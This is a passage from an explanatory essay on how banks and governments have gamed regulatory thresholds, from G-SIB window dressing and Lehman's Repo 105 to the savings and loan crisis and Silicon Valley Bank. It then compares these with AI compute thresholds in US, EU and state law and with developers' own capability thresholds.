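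Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, had better data, covering 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks that could expect to land just below a line with banks that were above a line or far from one. Before the surcharge took effect in 2016, the two groups behaved alike at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below a line cut their derivatives much more than the others. They attribute about €30 trillion of the year-end fall (3 to 5 percent of the world market) to the G-SIB rule. The figure is so large because it is "notional", meaning the sum on which the banks calculate payments to each other, and they owe only a small fraction of it.

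The rule explains nearly half of a typical year-end fall of just under €70 trillion. The evidence for repo was weaker, and Naylor and his co-authors drew more cautious conclusions about it.

In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed to replace many of the year-end figures with averages of daily or monthly values. Banks objected to some details. ISDA, which represents the derivatives industry, asked for monthly rather than daily averages of derivatives. It argued that banks regularly cancel offsetting contracts, a practice called compression, and that a daily average would include contracts that build up temporarily between cancellations.

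The objection has some merit. Compression, which cancels redundant contracts, is ordinary risk management and does leave a bank with fewer of them. But a daily average is much harder to game than monthly figures, which would give banks twelve known dates a year to prepare for. Some dealers already pull back from repo at month-ends.

The Federal Reserve also proposed to make the surcharge rise in smaller, more closely spaced steps. A bank would then gain less by slipping below a step, but more banks would be close to one, so without averaging, more banks could be tempted to try.

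The Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026) announced the Committee's final amendments in October. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, so nobody yet knows whether the changes work. The experience of American repo dealers suggests they will help.

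### Lehman's Repo 105

Before its collapse in September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers did something worse than ordinary window dressing. *Short-Term Funding Markets and Systemic Risk* (Munyan, 2015) reports that Lehman used repo to hide up to $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of each quarter.

A normal repo is recorded as a loan, so the securities and the debt both stay on the borrower's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth 105 for every 100 of cash, more than lenders normally required, and used the larger margin to justify recording the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay down other debts, which made its balance sheet look smaller. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again and took the securities back, as it had agreed to do from the start. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, calculated that this lowered Lehman's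 reported net leverage in mid-2008 from 13.9 to 12.1.

The foreign dealers in Munyan's repo study seem to have actually sold their securities, and Munyan found no obligation to buy them back, so the dealers really were smaller for a few days. Lehman, by contrast, owed the same money to the same lenders throughout, and it was mainly trying to reassure investors and rating agencies rather than to meet a regulatory minimum.

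The Securities and Exchange Commission then questioned other financial companies about similar practices. In 2011 the American accounting standard-setter removed the test that Lehman had relied on, so a bigger cushion no longer turns a repo into a sale. But the change doesn't affect a dealer that sells securities outright for a week.

### Moving assets to another company

A bank can also move assets off its balance sheet for much longer than a week. Before 2007, many banks set up separate companies, called conduits, to buy loans and securities. A conduit raised the money by selling short-term debt, called asset-backed commercial paper, to money market funds and other investors. The bank no longer owned the assets, so it needed much less capital. But it usually promised to provide funding if investors stopped buying the paper.

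Under the basic Basel rule, a bank that keeps $100 of company loans needs $8 of capital. If the same loans were in a conduit that the bank backed with a short-term "liquidity" guarantee, American regulators required no capital before 2004. From 2004 they counted the guarantee at a tenth of the assets it covered, so the bank needed $0.80. This low requirement made sense if the guarantee covered only a temporary shortage of buyers for the conduit's paper. In practice, the paper came due so quickly that investors could usually get their money from the bank before the assets officially defaulted.

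*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) shows that the banks had kept most of the risk they appeared to pass on to investors. Conduits held about $1.3 trillion when investors began to pull out in August 2007. The banks honoured their guarantees, so investors lost money on only a small share of the conduits' commercial paper. Share prices fell further at banks with more exposure to conduits. Banks with less capital had also been more likely to choose the type of guarantee that required less capital, which suggests that avoiding the requirement was an important motive.

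Securitisation can be a legitimate way to reduce a bank's capital requirement. If a bank sells its loans outright and the buyers bear the losses, the requirement should fall. A regulator therefore has to look at who pays when the loans go bad. Regulators in Spain and Portugal did roughly this by requiring the same capital whether a bank kept the assets or put them in a conduit it had guaranteed. Acharya and his co-authors found that Spanish and Portuguese banks did not sponsor such conduits.

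Other countries changed their rules after the crisis. The Basel Committee raised the weight on short-term liquidity guarantees from 20 to 50 percent in its standard method, and new American accounting rules brought many conduits back onto their sponsors' balance sheets in 2010. The market has never returned to its 2007 size, but the run caused much of the decline, since the market had already lost about a third of its value by the end of 2007, before any of these changes. The absence of conduits in Spain and Portugal is better evidence that a stricter rule works.

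### Reporting lower risk weights

A bank that keeps its assets can still report them as safer than they are. Basel II, the 2004 revision of the accord, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and a lower estimate meant a lower risk weight.

Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 rich countries for *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (2014). Once supervisors approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets fell relative to its total assets. The fall was larger at banks with little capital and in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers.

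That pattern is suspicious but not conclusive. A good model should give safe loans a lower weight, and a bank might move into safer lending to get those lower weights. To rule out these explanations, researchers need to know how the loans turned out or how other banks rated the same borrowers.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used loan-level data from Germany. Banks there moved their portfolios onto models in stages, so the study could compare loans under the models with loans still under the standard rules. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. The loans under the models defaulted more often than the others, even though they carried lower risk weights. They also carried higher interest rates, so the banks seem to have understood the risk when they set prices, even though they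 reported lower risk to the supervisor.

Matthew Plosser and João Santos provide the second kind of evidence in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's risk separately. Plosser and Santos compared these estimates for American loans and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. Across a whole portfolio, the average estimated probability of default could differ by as much as 1 percentage point. They calculated that in this extreme case, the gap could improve a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9 to 12 percent. Better lending can't explain these differences, because the borrowers are the same.

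In 2013 the Basel Committee ran its own test, asking 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same hypothetical set of loans to governments, banks and companies. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, switching to another bank's way of estimating risk could move the ratio up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. Most of the banks were within 1 point of the benchmark. The Committee also estimated that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' actual risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. So the models do reflect real differences in risk, but they also leave weak banks enough room to change their ratios meaningfully.

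Regulators responded with the output floor, which French and American negotiators settled on in 2017. It stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of the figure the standard method gives. Suppose the standard method gives a bank 100 and its own models give 50. The bank must now use 72.5, so its minimum capital, which is 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, rises from 4 to 5.8. If its models gave 80, the floor would not affect it, even if an honest estimate would be 95.

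The floor also hurts some honest banks. If a bank's loans are safe enough that its models correctly give 50, it still has to hold capital as if they were riskier. Keeping its safest loans doesn't lower the capital it must hold, so it may replace some of them with riskier ones that pay more. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50 percent in 2025 and won't reach 72.5 percent until 2030, so there is little evidence yet of how banks respond.

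### Staying small, or jumping past the line

Some thresholds depend only on a bank's size. The American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed new restrictions on banks with $10 billion in assets, including supervision by a new consumer agency and a cap on the fees they earn from debit cards. At $50 billion, it added tougher standards for capital, liquidity and planning for failure.

A bank bears most of the cost as soon as it crosses the threshold. Suppose that passing $10 billion in assets costs a bank $15 million a year in lost card fees and extra staff, and that it earns 1 percent a year on its assets. If it has $9.9 billion, it needs another $1.5 billion in assets to recover the cost. The bank therefore has reason either to stop growing or to grow well past the threshold, and the fastest way to do that is to merge with another bank.

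Researchers can look for banks that stop growing just below a threshold. They fit a smooth curve to the number of banks of each size, leaving out those near the threshold, and check whether there are more banks just below it than the curve predicts and fewer just above. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao, 2023) found this bunching and used it to estimate how much the rules cost banks, on the assumption that a bank will give up growth only if crossing the threshold would cost it more than the growth is worth. The estimated costs were substantial, but much lower than banks had claimed.

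New York Community Bancorp sold loans to keep its assets below the $50 billion threshold, ending 2016 with $48.9 billion and 2017 with $49.1 billion. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion, and the bank ended that year with $51.9 billion.

I wouldn't call this evasion, because a bank that stays at $49 billion really is smaller than it would otherwise be, and its failure would do less damage. Borrowers it might have served lose out, and so do customers in places where a merger reduces competition. Bunching becomes evasion when a bank shrinks only on paper or for a day, and whether it can do that depends on how the regulator measures size. The $50 billion line used an average over four quarters, but the debit card cap uses a bank's assets on 31 December, so a bank slightly over $10 billion can escape the cap by selling assets just before the new year.

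A fixed dollar amount also catches more banks over time, because inflation alone makes them grow. The Federal Reserve is considering adjusting its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, EconoTimes reported. The Fed also plans to raise the size at which tougher standards apply, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Indexing would stop inflation from pushing banks over a threshold, but banks would still have a reason to bunch just below it.

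### Reserves that a country cannot spend

Governments have used some of the same techniques. In the first half of 1997, investors bet heavily that Thailand would have to devalue its currency, and the central bank spent dollars to defend the baht. To keep its published reserves from shrinking, the bank used swaps, in which it received dollars immediately and promised to return them months later.

Suppose a central bank starts with $30 billion in reserves and spends $10 billion to buy its own currency. It then gets $10 billion from a bank through a swap and must return the money in three months. Its published reserves are back at $30 billion, but only $20 billion is its own. It can repeat this until it owes nearly all of its published reserves.

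Thailand came close to gaming the rule that a country should hold enough reserves to cover three months of imports. When it let the baht float on 2 July 1997, its published reserves were about $32 billion, enough for more than five months of imports at the previous year's rate. After subtracting the foreign currency the central bank had promised to deliver, only about $2.8 billion remained, enough for two weeks. The government disclosed the scale of these commitments only in August, when it needed a loan from the IMF.

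By late November 1997, Korea's central bank had deposited a large part of its reserves with the foreign branches of Korean banks, which used the deposits to repay foreign lenders that were pulling out. The dollars still counted as reserves, but the central bank could not withdraw them without causing the branches to default. At the end of that month, Korea reported reserves of $24.4 billion, but about $17 billion of this was with the branches, and the central bank could use only $7.3 billion.

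Neither country was trying to meet a legal minimum, and both techniques have ordinary uses. Central banks often use swaps to manage the money supply, and depositing dollars with a country's own banks can be a reasonable way to support them. The single published total misled investors because it included dollars that the central bank had already promised to others or could not get back.

The IMF responded in 1999 with a more detailed reporting template for countries that subscribe to its data standard. These countries must publish their outstanding forward and swap commitments, which would have revealed Thailand's. They must also list deposits with their own banks separately and show how much is in branches abroad, which would have revealed Korea's deposits there.

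Countries can still inflate the headline figure, as Turkey did in 2019 and 2020 when its central bank borrowed dollars from local banks through swaps. But it had to publish those swaps, so analysts could subtract them without waiting for the country to ask the IMF for help.

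## What happens when an institution reaches the line?

A regulator with accurate figures still has to act on them. In the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of lenders that had run out of capital stay open. Choosing not to act when an institution has breached a threshold is called forbearance. Later rules made the response more automatic, but they may also have made banks afraid to use capital meant for emergencies.

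### The savings and loan crisis

A savings and loan association (S&L) took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and used them to make fixed-rate home loans that lasted decades. When interest rates soared around 1980, S&Ls had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the agency that insures American bank deposits, the industry's tangible capital fell from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 percent in 1982. By then 415 S&Ls were insolvent.

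The S&Ls' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut the capital minimum from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. It also loosened the accounting rules, so that S&Ls could report capital they didn't have.

The most important change concerned goodwill. Suppose a healthy S&L took over a failed one that owed a depositor $100,000 and had a single $100,000 mortgage, now worth only $80,000 because interest rates had risen. The buyer could fill the $20,000 hole with an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years, at $500 a year. Meanwhile, it could record the mortgage's rise back to $100,000 as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. The takeover therefore added $1,500 a year to reported profit for a decade, even though the $20,000 loss had already happened. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of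 the capital that S&Ls reported under the Board's rules.

The case for waiting had some merit. Many officials thought the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The S&L insurance fund also had only $6.3 billion, and a national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion.

Interest rates did fall in 1983, and many S&Ls became profitable again. But insolvent ones still controlled 35 percent of the industry's assets, and the Board let them grow. Their owners had every reason to gamble because they had no capital left to lose, and insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money. New laws also let S&Ls lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. The industry's assets grew by 56 percent in three years.

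When the Board tried to crack down in late 1984, its own accounting rules kept it from acting until an S&L was insolvent by the lax official measure. Only 71 were, compared with 695 by the tangible measure. In February 1987 it tried another kind of forbearance. GAO reported that the Board kept the 3 percent minimum on paper but announced that it was "unlikely to take administrative action" to enforce it.

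The crisis cost about $160 billion. The difference between that and $25 billion somewhat overstates the cost of delay, because the lower figure is a rough estimate and the collapse of property prices in the Southwest would have hurt many lenders anyway. The FDIC gave similar relief to the savings banks it insured, and it did less damage there. The commission thought this was partly because the FDIC limited the banks' growth and allowed fewer accounting tricks. Letting a weak institution stay open is much riskier if it can also expand.

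### Prompt corrective action

Bank regulators had been slow too. *Bank Supervision*, a review from before Congress changed the law, looked at 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have taken stronger measures in 37. Some of these banks had known what was causing their problems and done nothing.

In 1991 Congress took away part of the regulators' discretion. Under a system called prompt corrective action, they must sort banks into five categories by capital and impose tougher measures as a bank falls from one to the next. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds that applied during the 2008 crisis:

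| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 capital ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

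A bank must pass all three tests to count as well or adequately capitalised. For example, a fast-growing bank with a total ratio of 9 percent, a Tier 1 ratio of 6 percent and a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent is undercapitalised.

A bank that is only adequately capitalised faces limits on deposits it gets through brokers, which had helped many S&Ls grow quickly. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth, stop paying dividends and write a plan to restore its capital. Regulators can force out the managers of a failing bank, and they must generally close a critically undercapitalised one within 90 days. The idea was to close a bank while it still had a little equity, so that the insurance fund would lose little or nothing.

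### Why the capital triggers came late

There were few bank failures for the next 15 years, so the system had its first serious test in the 2008 crisis. GAO counted 569 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and September 2010:

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
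| Open and off both lists | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as those at the 25 banks that failed without first becoming undercapitalised.

Regulators had mostly followed the rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, concluded that the law had limited forbearance and stopped failing banks from gambling as S&Ls had. But little could save a bank once it became undercapitalised. Using a slightly different period, the evaluation found that 60 percent of such banks failed.

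A bank's reported capital falls late because its loans go bad before it records the losses. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100, deposits of 98 and equity of 2. Regulators close it on schedule, but its loans to property developers sell for much less than their reported value, and its assets bring in only 85 in total. The insurance fund has to cover the remaining 13. Banks also declined faster than the law's designers had expected, and nearly half of those that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

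Regulators usually knew about the trouble earlier. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. A companion provision of the 1991 law let regulators act on weaknesses other than low capital, but they rarely used it. The inspectors found that regulators still had difficulty restraining a bank while its risky business was profitable, as they had in the 1980s.

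GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other warning signs, such as bad loans or heavy concentration in one kind of lending. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted some change to the system, and higher capital thresholds were among the most popular options. The outcomes in the table support higher thresholds, because so few banks recovered after crossing a line that the line was probably too low to give much warning. But the table leaves out every bank that raised capital to avoid crossing the line, so it understates what the system achieved.

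### A buffer that banks are afraid to use

Charles Goodhart's *Liquidity Risk Management* (2007) illustrates the opposite problem with a story. A traveller arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi waiting. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule requires one taxi to be at the station at all times.

Goodhart was writing about liquid assets, such as cash and government bonds, which a bank can use to repay depositors quickly. If the bank must always hold them, it cannot spend them in a crisis. He thought this was partly true of capital too. If the minimum is 8 percent, a bank can lose only the capital it has above that without breaking the rule.

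Basel III tried to solve this with buffers that a bank may use in bad times. A bank that does so faces limits on dividends, bonuses and the interest on certain loss-absorbing bonds. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, supervisors encouraged banks to use their buffers and keep lending.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) collects the evidence on what banks did:

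- Berróspide and colleagues compared 16 American bank holding companies. Those with less spare capital above their buffers reduced lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to the others, and were 4.6 points more likely to end a lending relationship.
- Couaillier and colleagues found that the quarter of euro-area banks with the least spare capital cut credit to companies by about 3.5 percentage points compared with other banks. Their borrowers could not fully replace the money elsewhere.
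- Duncan and colleagues found no significant relationship across a broad set of American banks.

The Committee's own results were mixed. Banks with more spare capital lent more, but the relationship was not statistically significant after the Committee controlled for other differences between banks, which also reduced its sample from 152 banks to 126. Governments supported borrowers so generously in 2020 that few banks needed their buffers. In 2021 the Committee said the framework "has not yet been clearly tested", according to IFR's *Capital buffers face tweak amid stigma stress*.

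Banks probably still avoid using their buffers. In late 2005, before the financial crisis, many American banks had total capital ratios just above the 10 percent needed to count as well capitalised, even though the legal minimum was 8. Investors also have good reason to dislike a bank that uses its buffer. In a Bank of England speech, *Capital and (for a change) Liquidity Buffers*, Saporta (2022) explained that a shareholder who misses a dividend still has a claim on the bank's future profits, but a holder of the bank's loss-absorbing bonds never recovers a missed interest payment. In 2020, banks that had issued more of these bonds and had little spare capital did more to protect their ratios, and they cut lending.

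Removing the payout limits would be a poor solution, because before 2008 some banks kept paying dividends while their losses mounted, which left them weaker when the crisis peaked. Saporta proposed letting supervisors lower the main Basel buffer, the conservation buffer, in a severe crisis and temporarily restrict payouts at all banks. Investors would then have less reason to treat a missed dividend as a sign that a particular bank was in trouble.

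Saporta's plan looks a little like what the Bank Board did in 1982, since the regulator lowers a requirement as banks weaken. But under the plan, banks would already have built up the capital, and stress tests would inform the decision to release it. The Bank Board had no such reserve to release and covered the shortage with accounting changes.

Goodhart wanted supervisors to use more judgment and fewer minimums. He thought any minimums needed a ladder of increasingly severe sanctions, because without one supervisors would be more likely to put off acting. Small steps should also make banks less afraid of entering a buffer. Most of the 13 countries in a Basel Committee survey tightened payout limits gradually as capital fell, but five banned payouts completely as soon as a bank entered its buffer.

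### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion line

Legislators can also move a threshold so that an institution no longer reaches it. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically face enhanced supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Supporters argued that the old line treated ordinary regional lenders like Wall Street banks. Tufts and Moloney note that American regulators had already used the $250 billion figure in 2007 to decide which banks had to adopt the model-based rules of Basel II.

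The change went far beyond matching inflation, which would have raised the line from $50 billion in 2010 to about $58 billion in 2018. Matching the growth of the whole economy would have raised it to about $69 billion. Congress still let the Federal Reserve apply tougher rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 the Fed exempted many of them from much of the old regime.

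Silicon Valley Bank had about $57 billion in assets at the end of 2018, enough to cross the old line. Three years later it had more than $200 billion. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The bank still counted as well capitalised when the run began on 9 March 2023. Customers withdrew $42 billion that day and were trying to take out another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank.

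Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure that April. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also blamed supervisors for missing how serious its problems were and for not making it fix the ones they found. He argued that the changes after 2018 had weakened the rules and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Under the new rules, it would not have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024.

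Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes, rejected this part of the review. Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, also attributed the failure mainly to poor management and supervision. Plenty of evidence supports this view. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. When its own models showed too much interest rate risk, managers changed the assumptions and left much of the risk in place. A stress test might not have helped, because the Fed's scenarios at the time mostly assumed falling interest rates.

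Management deserves most of the blame, but the liquidity estimates are good evidence that moving the threshold mattered. Under the old rules, the bank would have breached a liquidity requirement about three months before the run. It is much less certain that supervisors would have acted, since they had already left many known problems unresolved.

### Looser requirements in 2025 and 2026

Since then, regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have eased some of the rules they wrote after 2008. In November 2025 American regulators lowered the enhanced leverage ratio, a requirement for the country's largest banks on top of the 3 percent international minimum. Parent companies had needed a leverage ratio of 5 percent, and their insured banks 6 percent. A parent now needs 3 percent plus half of its surcharge for global importance, calculated by the international method, so a parent with a 2 percent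 surcharge needs 4 percent. The same formula applies to insured banks, but their requirement is capped at 4 percent.

The regulators argued that a leverage ratio, which ignores risk, should be a backstop. If it is the strictest rule a bank faces, the bank has a reason to trade fewer US Treasury bonds, even when the market badly needs buyers. Federal Reserve History records that in 2020 regulators temporarily left Treasuries out of the calculation to ease strains in that market.

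Barr voted against the change, arguing that it would leave insured banks with much less capital and increase the deposit insurance fund's potential losses. He also doubted that banks would use the extra room to support the Treasury market in a crisis. The regulators estimated that required capital would fall by more than $200 billion at the insured banks but only about $13 billion at their parents, which still have to meet other requirements. So most of the money should stay within the banking groups, though it may leave the banks that hold the deposits. The leverage ratio was also the better guide to which large banks failed in 2008, which is a reason to be careful about weakening it.

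In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital across the banking system from about 14 percent of risk-weighted assets to about 13 percent. It said banks' average risk weights had fallen, some banks had become less important to the system, and regulators now measured risk better. It also planned more work on making buffers usable. The fall in risk weights justifies a lower benchmark only if banks' loans have become safer. It could also mean that banks' models are understating risk, as they have before.

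The Federal Reserve's plan to raise its size threshold for tougher standards revives the argument of 2018. Supporters say that economic growth and inflation have pushed banks over a threshold that was never meant to catch them. That is a good argument for indexing the threshold, but a larger increase needs a separate justification, and Silicon Valley Bank is a clear reason not to assume that a bank below the threshold cannot cause wider trouble.

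American proposals on large financial firms that aren't banks have reopened a similar dispute. Since 2010 a council of regulators has been able to designate such a firm as systemically important and put it under Federal Reserve supervision. It designated four, including the insurers AIG and MetLife, but none is still on the list. In 2019 the council decided to try regulating risky activities across the whole market before designating individual firms. It would also first weigh the costs and benefits of a designation and consider how likely the firm was to get into serious trouble.

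Supporters of that approach say designation is expensive, puts one firm at a competitive disadvantage and may miss the same risk elsewhere. The council dropped these conditions in 2023, when Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, argued that they made designation too slow to be useful. Yellen had the better argument about likely failure, because by the time regulators can show that a large firm is likely to fail, its lenders can probably see it too, and closer supervision may come too late.

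## How were the AI thresholds chosen?

Legislators select AI models for closer attention mainly by size, measured in training computation, much as bank regulators select firms. Developers write their own thresholds in prose, but these also contain numbers, often in the footnotes.

### The legal numbers

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate its training computation. The usual formula is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

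| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can add models below the line |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million in computing costs |

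No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when President Biden signed the executive order, so that threshold was aimed at the next generation. One existing model appeared to exceed the biological limit. Both figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions. Based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the first model above 10^26 was probably xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

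European negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. The European Commission says its purpose is "to capture the most advanced models", which then meant OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, though its developer can argue otherwise.

So the American threshold was just above the best models of 2023, and the European one was just below them. The Basel Committee had also looked at where existing banks stood before it chose 8 percent. Picking a number this way is practical, but it doesn't show that danger begins there.

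California adopted the American figure of 10^26 operations. Its first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that exceeded that figure and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still uses 10^26 but reserves the heavier duties for companies with high revenue.

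The RAISE Act originally also covered any model trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that added California's $500 million revenue test. The office that will oversee developers is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

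### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Training runs are doubling in size roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, seven doublings would bring the largest run in late 2026 to around 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 26 times the American threshold. By Epoch AI's count, the number of models above the European threshold grew from one or two to more than 30 by mid-2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

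Meanwhile, the computation developers need to reach a given ability is falling by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). At those rates, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take between about 5 × 10^19 and 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as still near the state of the art in August 2025, although its training used only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold.

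Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It has to rise as training runs grow if it is meant to single out the few most advanced models, but it has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to catch every model that can do what GPT-4 could do. The AI Act supports both readings. It covers the most advanced models at any given time, but its recital 111, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says the threshold should be adjusted for better algorithms and hardware.

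Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, proposed regular reviews. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the study also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

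### A cheap first filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). More computation generally gives a model more abilities, and before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much it will use. Outsiders can check the figure against the hardware involved. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as a first filter, as Koessler also proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

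In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticizes the thresholds. Hooker argues that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since newer small models often beat older large ones. Better data, or more time to work on each answer, can improve a model without more computation in training. Governments also gave no evidence for the particular numbers they chose. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that moves as models change, and combine it with other measures of risk.

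Developers could also stay below the threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four known ways to get advanced abilities from a smaller training run:

- fine-tuning a smaller existing model
- reusing parts of other models
- expanding a model that is already trained
- spending more computation when the model answers questions

None of the legal regimes the paper reviews attaches duties to the last of these. All four are also ordinary engineering practices, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether a developer was using them to evade a threshold or to save resources.

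Hooker's objections rule out treating 10^25 as the point where danger starts, but they are weaker against using it as a first filter. If a false alarm leads only to some extra testing, it costs little compared with a training run worth tens of millions of dollars, and the formula for the best cut-off then gives a low number. Such a filter still misses small, dangerous models. The European threshold also triggers legal duties as soon as a model crosses it, which makes false alarms more expensive and helps explain why governments argue about where the line should be.

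### What the developers wrote

The leading developers all have thresholds for help with biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. The table gives the main ones in simplified form. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, as current. The OpenAI wording is from April 2025 and the Google DeepMind wording is from September 2025.

| Developer | Biological or chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
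|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
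| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Automates any Google team working on AI at comparable cost, or makes progress much faster than in the past |

Google DeepMind's February 2025 version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of much faster progress, but the later September version gives no number.

Anthropic's policy puts many of its precise details in footnotes. Its second weapons threshold concerns novel agents that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model meets this threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit a world-leading specialist. Anthropic suggests that such a team might have millions of dollars, that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and that the baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

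In the research threshold, "competitive costs" means within a factor of 5. If Anthropic's researchers cost $200 million a year, a model that could do all their work for $1 billion would count. The policy gives no reason for choosing 5, but the exact number may not matter much. If the cost of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that costs five times as much as the researchers will match their cost in about 18 months.

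### Why double 9 is 81

The other way to reach Anthropic's research threshold is to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. Suppose in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computation and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these are worth 9 times as much computation, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold "effective scaleup".

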